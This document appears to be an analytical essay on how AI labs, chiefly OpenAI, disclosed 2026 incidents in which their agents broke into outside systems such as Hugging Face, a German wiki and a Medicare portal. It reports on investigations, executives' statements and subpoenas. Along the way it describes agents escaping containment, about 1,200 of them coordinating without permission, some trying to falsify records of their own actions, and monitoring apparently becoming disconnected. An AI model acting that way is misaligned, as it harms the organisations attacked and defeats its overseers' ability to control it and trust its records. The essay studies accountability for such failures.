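Concealment doesn't account for all of the fivefold difference in losses between hidden and disclosed attacks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) attributes the difference mainly to companies hiding the worst attacks, which gave investors more to be upset about. It also attributes part of the difference to investors punishing the concealment itself. After adjustment for severity and for differences between the companies, a hidden attack was still associated with a three-day share-price fall of about 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for a disclosed one.

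If disclosing a failure lowers a company's share price by 0.5% and being caught lowers it by 1.7%, as those adjusted figures suggest, then a company that cares only about its share price that week should disclose when it thinks the chance of being caught is above 0.5/1.7, or roughly 30%. OpenAI's chance of being caught in July was well above that because Hugging Face was investigating, while Anthropic's was probably well below it because its victims had noticed nothing.

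Amir and colleagues made a different estimate, of how suspicious investors have to be before companies speak up. They applied Dye's model in three steps:

1. Assume that the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Their average is 0.72%, so the worst attack that companies still disclose costs 1.44%.
2. Hidden attacks cost 3.56% on average. If investors think there is a probability p that a silent company is hiding one, they mark it down by p × 3.56%.
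3. A company with a loss of 1.44% is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when p × 3.56 = 1.44, which gives p of about 40%.

At lower levels of suspicion, such a company does better by keeping quiet. The 40% figure depends heavily on the assumptions, and the study's other methods give figures from 20% upwards. But the pattern is plausible for AI labs. Before July 2026, hardly anyone suspected that labs' agents were breaking into other companies, so investors had no reason to value a lab less for saying nothing.

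The companies that hid attacks also had fewer analysts following them, about 10 on average compared with 14. This fits the idea that companies disclose more when outsiders are watching. The data can't include attacks that nobody revealed, which are the ones companies hid most successfully.

Newer studies disagree about how much a disclosure costs:

- Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 reports that 36 companies had to file under a 2023 US rule. Share prices fell by 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Small companies, worth less than $2 billion, fell by 7.49%, while larger ones rose by 0.43%. Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market.
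- *Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes a study by ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. Those that reported significant incidents between 2022 and 2024 did almost 5% worse than the market on average, and the gap grew over time.
- Biedova (2025), in *The Effect of Ransomware Disclosure on Stock Prices*, found no general fall after companies disclosed ransomware attacks. Results seemed to depend on whether disclosure was voluntary, on timing and on press coverage, among other things.
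- Becker (2022) reports on a study of more than 8,000 data leaks between 2008 and 2018, after which share prices hardly moved. The researchers suspected that other news had distracted investors, and found that companies tend to disclose on busy news days.

The frontier labs are all very large, so Block's result for larger companies is probably the most relevant. It suggests that an ordinary cyber incident would barely affect them. But the companies in these studies were normally victims of attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to explain why their own agents had carried out attacks, and investors might well judge that differently.

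### What followed the disclosures of 2026

Share prices can't show how investors reacted to the July admissions, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time. Meta was, but its break-in became public within about a day of its coding agent's launch, so either event could have moved its shares.

An opinion piece on Startbase, a German startup site, cites a count of press coverage by the analysis firm Coleo as evidence that the breach was good publicity. In that count, one of the few numbers available, Claude's models appeared more often than OpenAI's in German and international media before the breach, and OpenAI overtook Anthropic afterward. The count measures mentions, so an article accusing OpenAI of a crime adds as much as one praising its models. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, less than two weeks before its admission, and a major launch would have increased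 its coverage anyway.

The same launch makes it hard to judge customers' reaction to the breach from OpenAI's total users or revenue that summer. New subscribers who came for the new model may have offset others who left because of the breach. Anthropic's successful listing in November also doesn't show that its disclosures did no harm. Investors were buying a share in a fast-growing business, and they might have paid more for it without the incidents, or less if a journalist had uncovered them first.

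Comparing the labs with each other doesn't solve this problem, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had break-ins become public within about two weeks. Comparing OpenAI's own failures might work better. OpenAI itself announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, whereas outside researchers exposed the German wiki incident, so surveys of its customers before and after each could have measured the difference in trust. Even those surveys wouldn't show how disclosure compares with a rival keeping a similar failure secret, which is the comparison that matters most to a lab's executives.

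## Why do executives decline to answer while an investigation is open?

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met journalists in New York and put off their questions about the breach, saying that the company was still investigating. That was a reasonable answer to some questions, since OpenAI's first account of the breach turned out to be partly wrong. But OpenAI's staff had known since 5 July that agents had taken control of part of the company's own network, so it was a poor answer to other questions.

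### The round table

OpenAI hosted the event, a private round table for the media, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*. The same day, OpenAI added a voice feature to ChatGPT's desktop app, and Fortune (2026) quotes Brockman telling the journalists that voice would be "the interface of the future".

Forlini writes that Brockman "dodged questions" about the breach. OpenAI had not yet explained how its two models worked together or whether its internal controls had failed, and nobody had published the exact date of the attack. Brockman replied that OpenAI was "really trying to understand everything that happened" and was looking at every part of its pipeline.

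The open investigation Brockman cited was OpenAI's own. Outside advisers helped with it and a committee of OpenAI's board oversaw it, but OpenAI decided what to publish and when. In the remarks Forlini quotes, he mentions no police inquiry, court order or legal advice.

He spoke more freely about what the breach meant. Forlini reports that he called it "indicative of just the moment that we're in" and suggested that models were now good at so many things that companies struggled to keep track. When journalists asked about banning Chinese models in the United States, he said that having more models was good, but he did not go as far as opposing a ban. He also talked at some length about price, and disputed the idea that free models are "magically cheap" to run. But when the journalists asked whether it worried him that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to defend itself, he talked about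 giving defenders more tools.

Brockman was therefore willing to draw lessons from the breach before OpenAI had established what happened. If accuracy had been his only concern, he would have held back the lessons, which depend on the full facts, and given the date of the alert, which doesn't.

### Kwon and Altman in October

On 6 October, an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, why the government had not heard until September that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare portal in June. Kwon gave much the same reason as Brockman, that OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. Unlike Brockman, he said the delay had been a mistake. He said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue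 agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Kwon was talking about notification. He said OpenAI should have told the affected organisations sooner, which doesn't commit it to telling the public sooner.

In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on Politico's podcast *Decoded*. Asked whether he knew of misbehaviour that had not yet come to light, he said that OpenAI was "in the process of disclosing more incidents" and that he knew of nothing else as severe as the public cases. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, describes how he handled other difficult questions:

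- On the incidents still to come, he said that some involved security flaws, so OpenAI was giving the affected organisations time to fix them.
- On a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, he said he didn't know enough about the law to say whether OpenAI could be liable.
- On OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, he gave no specifics.
- On three safety researchers who had reportedly left after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator, he declined to comment.

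None of these answers relied on an unfinished investigation. Executives have several reasons for saying little, and they can say "we are still investigating" instead of giving any of them.

### Early facts may be wrong

The Hugging Face case strongly supports this reason. The three outside evaluators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, planned one visit to OpenAI's offices but made three, and each of the later visits changed their findings considerably. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a timeline of the evidence they had and what they could conclude from it. A transcript here is the record of what one agent did and how it reasoned.

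| Visit | Transcripts available | What the evaluators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | What kinds of messages the agents sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The findings published on 26 August |

After the second visit, the evaluators estimated that their 285 transcripts contained less than half of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated the share at about 30%. A report published at that point would have missed most of what the agents did.

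The evaluators also made mistakes. They thought a name in the agents' messages referred to a project stage, and learned only on the third visit that it was what an agent called itself. An AI agent helping them left a large amount of data out of an early draft figure, and they did not notice for some time.

One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, later wrote that she had started with "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she got wrong. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, but about 1,200 had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. She had also believed that they were after the test's answers, as OpenAI had said in July. On the second-to-last day, the team discovered that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions.

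OpenAI's own understanding was changing too. By Brockman's round table on 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the breach, but six days later they found another version still in use. If Brockman had announced the shutdown at the round table, he would have misinformed the journalists. OpenAI's account of when the agents' misbehaviour began also changed. Its Black Hat talk traced it back to 8 May, but the timeline in its technical report starts on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the internal software service that they later used for messages.

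However, this reason justifies waiting before explaining an event, and is much weaker for events that staff recorded when they happened:

| Question on 23 July | What OpenAI had | Good reason to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | An explanation that it later revised | Yes |
| Had it shut down all the models involved? | A report from staff that proved incomplete | Yes |
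| Had agents broken into OpenAI's own systems earlier in July? | Its staff's findings from 5 July | No |
| When did the alert come that led OpenAI to discover its role in the breach? | The time of the alert on 19 July | No |
| Did staff see warnings in May or June? | Some staff had seen them, but investigators may not have known yet | Unclear |

Brockman himself may not have heard about the events of 5 July. If so, he could have said he didn't know and promised to find out.

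### Statements can be used in court

In a lawsuit, the other side can usually quote a company president's public statements as evidence against the company. Lawyers call such statements admissions. Suppose Brockman had told the journalists that staff saw an alert in June and should have stopped the test. Someone suing OpenAI for negligence has to prove that it was careless, and his statement would have supplied much of that proof. If he later learned that the staff had good reasons to continue, he could explain the statement, but the other side could still quote it.

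Another concern is legal privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of court. American courts also partly protect material that lawyers or their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit. OpenAI lists the security company CrowdStrike among the "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that can protect the experts' analysis in this way. A company that publishes part of such an analysis may lose protection for that part and for related documents, so lawyers tend to advise silence until they have decided what to release.

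Attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. If an employee writes to a lawyer that an alert came in on 27 June, the letter may stay secret, but a court can still make the employee say when the alert came in. OpenAI could therefore have published the date without revealing anything its lawyers had said.

Legal caution may have influenced what OpenAI published first. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof that a company was negligent, so it is fairly safe to announce repairs and riskier to admit missed warnings. OpenAI's post of 21 July lists five actions the company was taking and mentions no missed warnings. But a company that only wanted to look competent would have written the same list.

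OpenAI has also admitted fault when it faced legal risk. When Kwon testified, the Australian government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law. He ran less risk than Brockman would have, because Australian courts generally can't use evidence given to a parliamentary committee against the witness. But OpenAI had already apologised to Australians the week before in a blog post, which has no such protection. This suggests that OpenAI treats legal risk like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, as one factor to weigh against others, and that enough political pressure can outweigh it.

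### Other organisations may still be exposed

On 23 July, OpenAI had a good reason to withhold one fact, the name of the software in which agents had found a previously unknown flaw. Other companies used the same software, and its maker might not yet have fixed the flaw. OpenAI named the software five days later.

The risk of helping someone repeat an attack doesn't justify withholding everything about an incident. Disclosing that an agent got into an unnamed organisation doesn't create that risk, and OpenAI disclosed this much in its July update about the four outside accounts.

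Altman told Politico that OpenAI often leaves it to the affected organisations to go public. This respects their wishes, but they may want to keep quiet for reasons such as embarrassment about a weak password. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, but its public page listed only 19 incidents by mid-October. The two figures may be consistent, because one incident can affect many organisations, but outsiders cannot check.

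In the Australian case, concern for victims was a reason to speak sooner. Kwon agreed that the agency running Medicare might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. An organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't fix the weakness or warn the people whose data it holds. While OpenAI was gathering facts, the agency remained exposed to anyone else who found the same weakness.

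### Official investigators may ask for silence

Police and regulators sometimes ask a company not to talk about a case. They may want to keep a suspect from learning what investigators know, or worry that witnesses will repeat the company's version instead of their own memories. The second worry could apply to a lab, since its employees are the main witnesses to how it responded to a warning.

There is no public evidence that anyone made such a request to OpenAI in July. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement, so a request is possible. But an executive who has received one can normally say so, and Brockman cited only OpenAI's own investigation.

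The officials known to have contacted OpenAI that summer wanted it to say more. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI published its technical report two days later, so an open official investigation didn't stop it from publishing and may have given it a reason to.

### Delay lets attention fade

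A company that delays its answers can hope that journalists will have moved on to other stories. Companies do seem to time their disclosures. The study of data leaks that Becker reported on found that they tend to disclose on busy news days. In the Hugging Face case, the warnings in May and June were the most embarrassing facts and among the last to come out.

But OpenAI did several things that kept the story in the news. It updated its post twice in late July and discussed the breach at Black Hat a week later. On 3 August it accepted the outside evaluators' offer to work with the records they already had so that they could publish sooner, but on 12 August it invited them back to study a much larger set. That probably delayed their report, but it also gave them roughly a thousand more transcripts in which to find embarrassing behaviour. A company that mainly wanted the public to forget would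 probably not have done that.

Brockman eventually discussed the subject in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he and the interviewer debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the breach. OpenAI may have welcomed the fading attention that came with the delay, but the evidence that it planned this is weak.

### How air-accident investigators handle the same problem

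Companies involved in an American air accident have to keep quiet about the investigation, but an independent body publishes the facts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, can make a manufacturer or airline a "party" to its investigation. The company supplies facts and technical knowledge, and agrees not to release any investigative information without the board's permission, even off the record. It takes no part in the analysis, and only the board determines the probable cause. Until the final report, only the board's staff may publish information from the investigation, and only facts they have verified.

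The board enforced this rule against Boeing in 2024. On 5 January, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. On 25 June, Elizabeth Lund, a Boeing senior vice president, released non-public information and speculated about possible causes of the accident while briefing journalists on quality improvements. The NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive on 27 June that some of what she had said was "either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB".

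Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the board was gathering. The board also said it would subpoena Boeing's witnesses for an August hearing, where Boeing could not question other participants. The board promised to give details of the briefing to the Department of Justice, which was already investigating Boeing over matters related to two earlier fatal crashes, according to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024).

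The board explained in its letter that the people involved in an investigation have to speak "with one voice" so the public doesn't get inaccurate information or facts out of context. Its complaints about Boeing show why a company is a poor choice of spokesman. A week before Lund's briefing, Boeing's chief engineer had said that a different incident, involving a Southwest Airlines jet, had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing". The board was still investigating and had not ruled out either cause.

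Boeing said it regretted overstepping and had wanted to "make clear our responsibility in the accident". Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details* (2024) adds that many people saw the briefing as an attempt to look more transparent before a big air show. Brockman's round table was similar in that he interpreted an unfinished case for journalists at his company's own event, on the day of a product launch. Under rules like the NTSB's, he would have had to withhold both the facts and his views on what the breach meant.

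The public did not have to wait for Boeing, though, because the board had published a preliminary report in February 2024, a month after the accident. The board looks for causes instead of assigning blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a finding about what went wrong carries less legal risk. OpenAI's executives were about as quiet about the facts as a party to an air-accident investigation has to be, but no independent board was publishing those facts.

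The board's thoroughness makes it slow, which would be a bigger drawback in AI. It adopted its final report on the door plug in June 2025, almost 18 months after the accident. A lab may release several new models in that time, so other labs would have to learn mostly from preliminary reports.

### What is missing when a company investigates itself

METR and Redwood's evaluators could work at OpenAI only because the company invited them. They examined the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI set, but not how OpenAI had investigated the breach. The warning in late May came before that period. The on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue fell within it but wasn't about the agents' behaviour, so nobody outside OpenAI has publicly examined that decision.

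The evaluators also had no power to make anyone answer. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they praised as forthcoming, and OpenAI gave them more records when they asked. But they depended on OpenAI's goodwill, while the NTSB could require Boeing's employees to appear at a public hearing. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong wrote that OpenAI should not take credit for independence until it allowed "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The commenter suggested that if OpenAI did not, lawmakers should consider forcing labs to accept outside investigators after serious incidents.

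The company under investigation also decides when the investigation ends. OpenAI published its main findings in August but kept open its review of how staff respond to incidents. That review is the part most likely to embarrass managers, and nobody outside OpenAI can require the company to finish it. Until it ends, executives can keep giving Brockman's answer to questions about how staff handled incidents.

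OpenAI describes the committee that oversaw the work as "independent Board-level oversight". Board members may well ask harder questions than managers would, but they have a duty to the organisation they are reviewing and can tell it what it did wrong without telling anyone else.

### Provisional statements with a date for the next one

While an investigation is open, a lab can publish what it knows, say what it doesn't know yet, and give a date for the next update. On 23 July, for example, Brockman could have said that agents had taken control of an internal software service by 5 July, that staff had rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later, and that OpenAI did not yet understand why the agents had targeted Hugging Face. He could also have promised another statement on 30 July, even if OpenAI had nothing new to report.

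OpenAI came fairly close to this. It called its first post "preliminary findings" and added to it a week later, but it offered a report only "in the coming weeks" instead of giving a date.

The date matters because, as Dye described, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or has nothing to say. If a lab promises an update for 30 July and misses it, people can reasonably become suspicious, whereas a lab that never gives a date can stay silent for another week without breaking a promise.

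Provisional statements carry several risks:

- **The first version can stick.** Cotra still believed that the agents had wanted the test's answers when she began her investigation, more than a week after OpenAI had said so. OpenAI had written that "all evidence suggests" this, which was too strong for a preliminary finding. A lab can reduce the risk by separating what its records show from what its staff infer.
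- **Reassurance is tempting.** It helps a lab at once, while the correction may come later, when fewer people are listening. Ten days after reports of Altman's assurance that he knew of nothing else as severe as the public cases, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, and it rated two of them "critical", as Forlini reports. This doesn't prove him wrong, because the earlier cases may have been worse, but few listeners would have expected that rating. Kwon was more careful. He said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, but would adjust its approach if it did.
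- **Corrections can be used in court.** Every update is another statement that an opponent can quote, and a correction makes it easy to argue that the earlier version was careless or dishonest. This risk is smaller for dates and events than for explanations.
- **Deadlines take up staff time.** The people who know the answers are often the ones still containing the damage. A rule that every update must contain news would encourage them to publish guesses, so a lab should be free to report that it has learned nothing since the last one.

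Interim statements are more useful when an investigation is large. Information Age reported that by October, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records for possible misalignment incidents, using around 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A search that large can take months, and if executives won't discuss anything until it ends, affected organisations and the public will wait that long for information.

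OpenAI's September procedure solves part of the problem by setting fixed deadlines. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports released on 17 September as the first under the new framework. But the deadlines don't cover large investigations, so an executive could still face journalists without a date to give them after a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

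## What have lawmakers and prosecutors got out of OpenAI?

American officials have got very little out of OpenAI that the public can read. Members of the House of Representatives received one written reply, which mostly cited material OpenAI had already published and didn't include the agents' logs. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, have stronger powers, but what a company gives them usually isn't made public unless a case goes to court. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026.

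### What each kind of demand can compel

A company doesn't have to answer a letter from a member of Congress. Congressional committees can compel answers with a subpoena, but the majority party normally decides whether to issue one. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, so a letter from a Republican chairman carried an implied threat of a subpoena that a Democrat's letter did not. Ignoring a question in a letter isn't a crime, but lying to a committee's investigation is, even without an oath.

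A preservation demand is a notice to a company to keep its records in case of a lawsuit. The company doesn't have to hand anything over. If it deliberately destroys relevant records, a judge can impose "spoliation" sanctions, for example by telling jurors to assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case. Grossman's sceptical customers similarly assume that a seller who says nothing is withholding bad news.

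A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence. A company that receives one can object that it is too broad or can withhold confidential legal advice, and a court settles the dispute if the two sides can't.

A witness at a hearing under oath faces follow-up questions, usually in public, and commits perjury if they knowingly give a false answer. Lawmakers can learn things from live questions that they don't learn from letters. For example, Jason Kwon conceded to Australian lawmakers that the Medicare agency might never have found its breach without help.

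### The demands in order

| Date (2026) | Demand | Power behind it | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | House cybersecurity subcommittee asks for a briefing | A request, but from a chairman in the majority | None | Unclear |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general demand that OpenAI keep its records | Court sanctions for destroying evidence | Immediate | OpenAI promises them its technical report |
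| 10 August | 29 House Democrats ask 23 questions and want the logs | Publicity | 24 August | Reply on 31 August, without the logs |
| 20 August | Alabama issues a subpoena with 16 requests | A legal order | 14 September | Unclear |
| 2 September | Representative Greg Casar repeats the unanswered questions | Publicity | 15 September | Unclear |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal asks seven questions | Publicity | 24 September | Unclear |
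| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley asks 16 questions and wants documents | A request, but from a chairman in the majority | 1 October | Unclear |
| 1 October | California announces a subpoena | A legal order | Unclear | Lawsuit on 16 November |

Another group of attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI on a wide range of topics in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). That investigation began before the breach.

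Republicans were involved from the start. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, had both signed the July request before Hawley sent his letter, although The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* suggests that Hawley's letter made the pressure bipartisan. Ogles and Ramirez's letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), was the mildest of the group, because they asked for a briefing and did not include a list of questions.

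The 15 attorneys general were all Republicans too. Their letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), lists 11 kinds of records that OpenAI must keep. One covers OpenAI's internal investigation and its public statements about the breach, which would include drafts. The letter also tells OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. Only a court could order OpenAI to stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking, but the letter asks it to stop them until it can show that it runs them safely.

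OpenAI answered that it would give the attorneys general a technical report once its review was complete, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. It had already promised to publish that report on 24 July, a week before the earliest of these letters. The demands therefore can't explain why OpenAI decided to publish the report, though they may have affected its contents.

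### The reply to the House

The August letter released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) contained 23 questions, many of them in several parts. Besides a timeline, they covered earlier escapes, warnings from staff and the instructions the agents had received, as well as whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for classifying dangerous models and protecting against them.

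OpenAI replied a week late, five days after publishing its technical report. Casar (2026) says OpenAI referred him to that report, the Black Hat talk, the METR and Redwood investigation, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the Artifactory software. OpenAI also said that its engineers were building automated shutdown procedures, but it had already described that work publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). For now, an alert goes to staff, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

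Pointing to a published report is a fair way to answer a question that the report answers. By 31 August, anyone could look up when the agents first got online and how OpenAI had discovered its role. But Casar called the reply "insufficient" and listed questions that the reports did not settle:

- How many times had models reached the internet without permission during training or tests? A footnote in the reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June but gave no number.
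- Had monitoring systems become disconnected in earlier tests, as a source told Reuters? OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied it.
- How had OpenAI classified the models under its own framework, and were the required safeguards in place before the test began?
- How often in the past year had a model used inside the company gone beyond its permitted limits, and whom did OpenAI tell?
- Had OpenAI shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any government agency? The reply named none.
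- What were the agents' prompt and scoring incentives?

Some of the 23 questions were unreasonable. Casar wanted OpenAI to commit to safeguards that would guarantee no repeat, which no honest lab could promise. OpenAI may also not have known how often its models had exceeded their limits, since it was still searching its records in October, but it could have said so. Its failure to answer the question about classification is harder to excuse, because OpenAI would either have had a record of its decision or have failed to make one.

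Casar had sent Anthropic a similar letter and was also dissatisfied with its answer. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Anthropic also withheld its logs, did not fully answer most of the questions and gave no count of models acting outside their limits. Perhaps neither lab knew its count. Competition may also have discouraged disclosure, since journalists could hold a published count against the first lab to release one while its rival's stayed secret.

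OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 17 September, two days after Casar's second deadline, which partly answered his question about other cases. But his letter was probably not the main cause, because outside researchers had exposed the German wiki earlier that month and OpenAI had then promised a new disclosure procedure.

### The senators' questions

Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. He also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

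The senator also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information. His letter, citing the New York Times, says they received data on a single week, but their own report covers two and a half weeks, from 26 June to 13 July. The complaint about limited access is still sound, but OpenAI could respond by correcting this mistake and leave the question unanswered.

Hawley chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he called it "reckless" to continue testing after staff had noticed agents misbehaving, and that he complained OpenAI's report "redacted many important details". He asked for internal communications as well as answers. OpenAI again responded publicly by referring to its report. A spokesperson told Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, that the company had carried out "an extensive investigation"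 and published the results.

That report did help Hawley. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's own timeline had shifted the argument from what happened to why the tests restarted, who approved the restart and where the late-May observation went. A senator can ask about those decisions only because OpenAI admitted that the warnings existed.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI answered either senator, or whether Congress has questioned any of its executives under oath about the breach. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September at which one of the outside investigators was due to speak. Senators could learn a lot from the briefing, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to tell them anything.

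### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer-protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands all documents on any incident besides the July breach in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer, account or network, no matter how long ago. It also demands all records of how OpenAI discovered the July breach. Those records could show when OpenAI's investigators found the late-May observation and the June alert, and so whether the company held them back for a month.

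The subpoena is much harder to evade than a letter. If OpenAI withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the document's date, author, recipients and subject. If it has destroyed a document, it must say who did so, when and why. The person who compiles the response must swear that the search was thorough and the response complete.

An oath can't prove that OpenAI has reported everything it knows, which is the weakness Milgrom saw in claims of full disclosure. But it does make a false claim much riskier. This protects only the attorney general, because nobody else gets to read the documents.

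Alabama has asked OpenAI to name everyone at the company who has ever raised a safety or security concern about any model test, which could discourage employees from speaking up internally. The state may be looking for witnesses, and the earlier letter from the 15 states asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. But employees who raised concerns in confidence might not want a prosecutor to have their names, and colleagues who hear about the request may avoid putting their own concerns in writing.

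OpenAI had grounds to resist. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama or its residents and that the order states no penalty for refusing. If OpenAI objected, the state would probably have to ask a court to enforce the order or accept a narrower one.

It isn't clear what OpenAI handed over by 14 September. Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* quotes Ashley Taylor, a partner at the law firm, as saying that Alabama would probably share OpenAI's answers with other states and check whether the answers could support a legal claim.

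### California's lawsuit

California had a connection with OpenAI that the other states lacked. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. Bonta had opened an investigation into the breach by early September. On 1 October he revealed that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

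He sued less than seven weeks later. The state argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also accuses OpenAI of building agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations.

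In early December the case was less than three weeks old. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so the court is unlikely to have ruled on anything important. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath before any trial, and some of that evidence would become public. OpenAI could avoid much of this by settling.

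Hugging Face itself had not sued by the end of July, and OpenAI had not agreed to either of its requests, one for the agents' traces and the other for computing power, according to The Next Web.

### Do official demands make a lab say more or less?

Official demands make a lab more likely to disclose a failure if they raise the chance that it will come out anyway, but less likely if an admission becomes evidence in a lawsuit. The share-price study of cyberattacks gives a starting point for weighing these effects. Share prices fell 0.5% when companies disclosed an attack and 1.7% when they were caught hiding one, so disclosing has the smaller expected loss if the chance of being caught is above roughly 30%.

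If a lawsuit costs the company another 1% whether it discloses the failure or is caught hiding it, disclosure costs 1.5% and exposure 2.7%. The company then does better to stay silent unless its chance of being caught is above 1.5/2.7, or about 56%. If courts add a further 2% for concealment, exposure costs 4.7% and the threshold falls back to about 32%. The legal costs are invented, but the calculation shows why liability for the failure alone can encourage silence, while an extra penalty for hiding it encourages disclosure.

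The preservation demand and the subpoenas raise the chance that a lab hiding a failure will be caught. After 3 August, OpenAI knew that 15 states wanted it to keep records of its own investigation, and that any of them might later ask to see those records. Three weeks later it disclosed its two most embarrassing facts, the late-May observation and the June alert. The threat of a subpoena may have made hiding them look pointless. But METR and Redwood were also about to publish, and OpenAI had already promised a full report, so it might have disclosed them anyway.

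There is also some evidence for the opposite effect. OpenAI's August report omits the details that would most help someone trying to prove negligence, such as the prompt, the full logs and the names of the people who let the tests continue. Privacy could explain the missing logs but not the missing prompt.

California's accusation that OpenAI misled the public makes it riskier to issue reassuring statements, such as the one in July that credited OpenAI's own team with discovering the activity. Because the state also claims the breach was foreseeable, it's riskier to admit earlier warnings, and OpenAI's August report describes several. A cautious lawyer at another lab could conclude from the lawsuit that it's safest to avoid both reassuring the public and disclosing earlier warnings.

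OpenAI kept publishing incidents in September and October, while Alabama and California were both investigating it. So far, legal pressure seems to have affected how much detail it gives more than whether it admits a failure. California's lawsuit is a stronger test, because the state is now asking a court to hold OpenAI responsible.

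## How did the failures that OpenAI had not announced come out?

Outsiders exposed several of the failures that became public after the Hugging Face breach. Independent researchers and Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had overrun a German wiki, and the Australian government announced that an agent had got into a Medicare portal. After the wiki story broke, OpenAI began publishing a series of cases that no outsider had reported.

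| Case | When it happened | Who told the public first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a customer of Modal Labs | July 2026 | An executive, through Reuters | 28 July |
| Takeover of a service inside OpenAI | By 5 July | OpenAI | 5 August |
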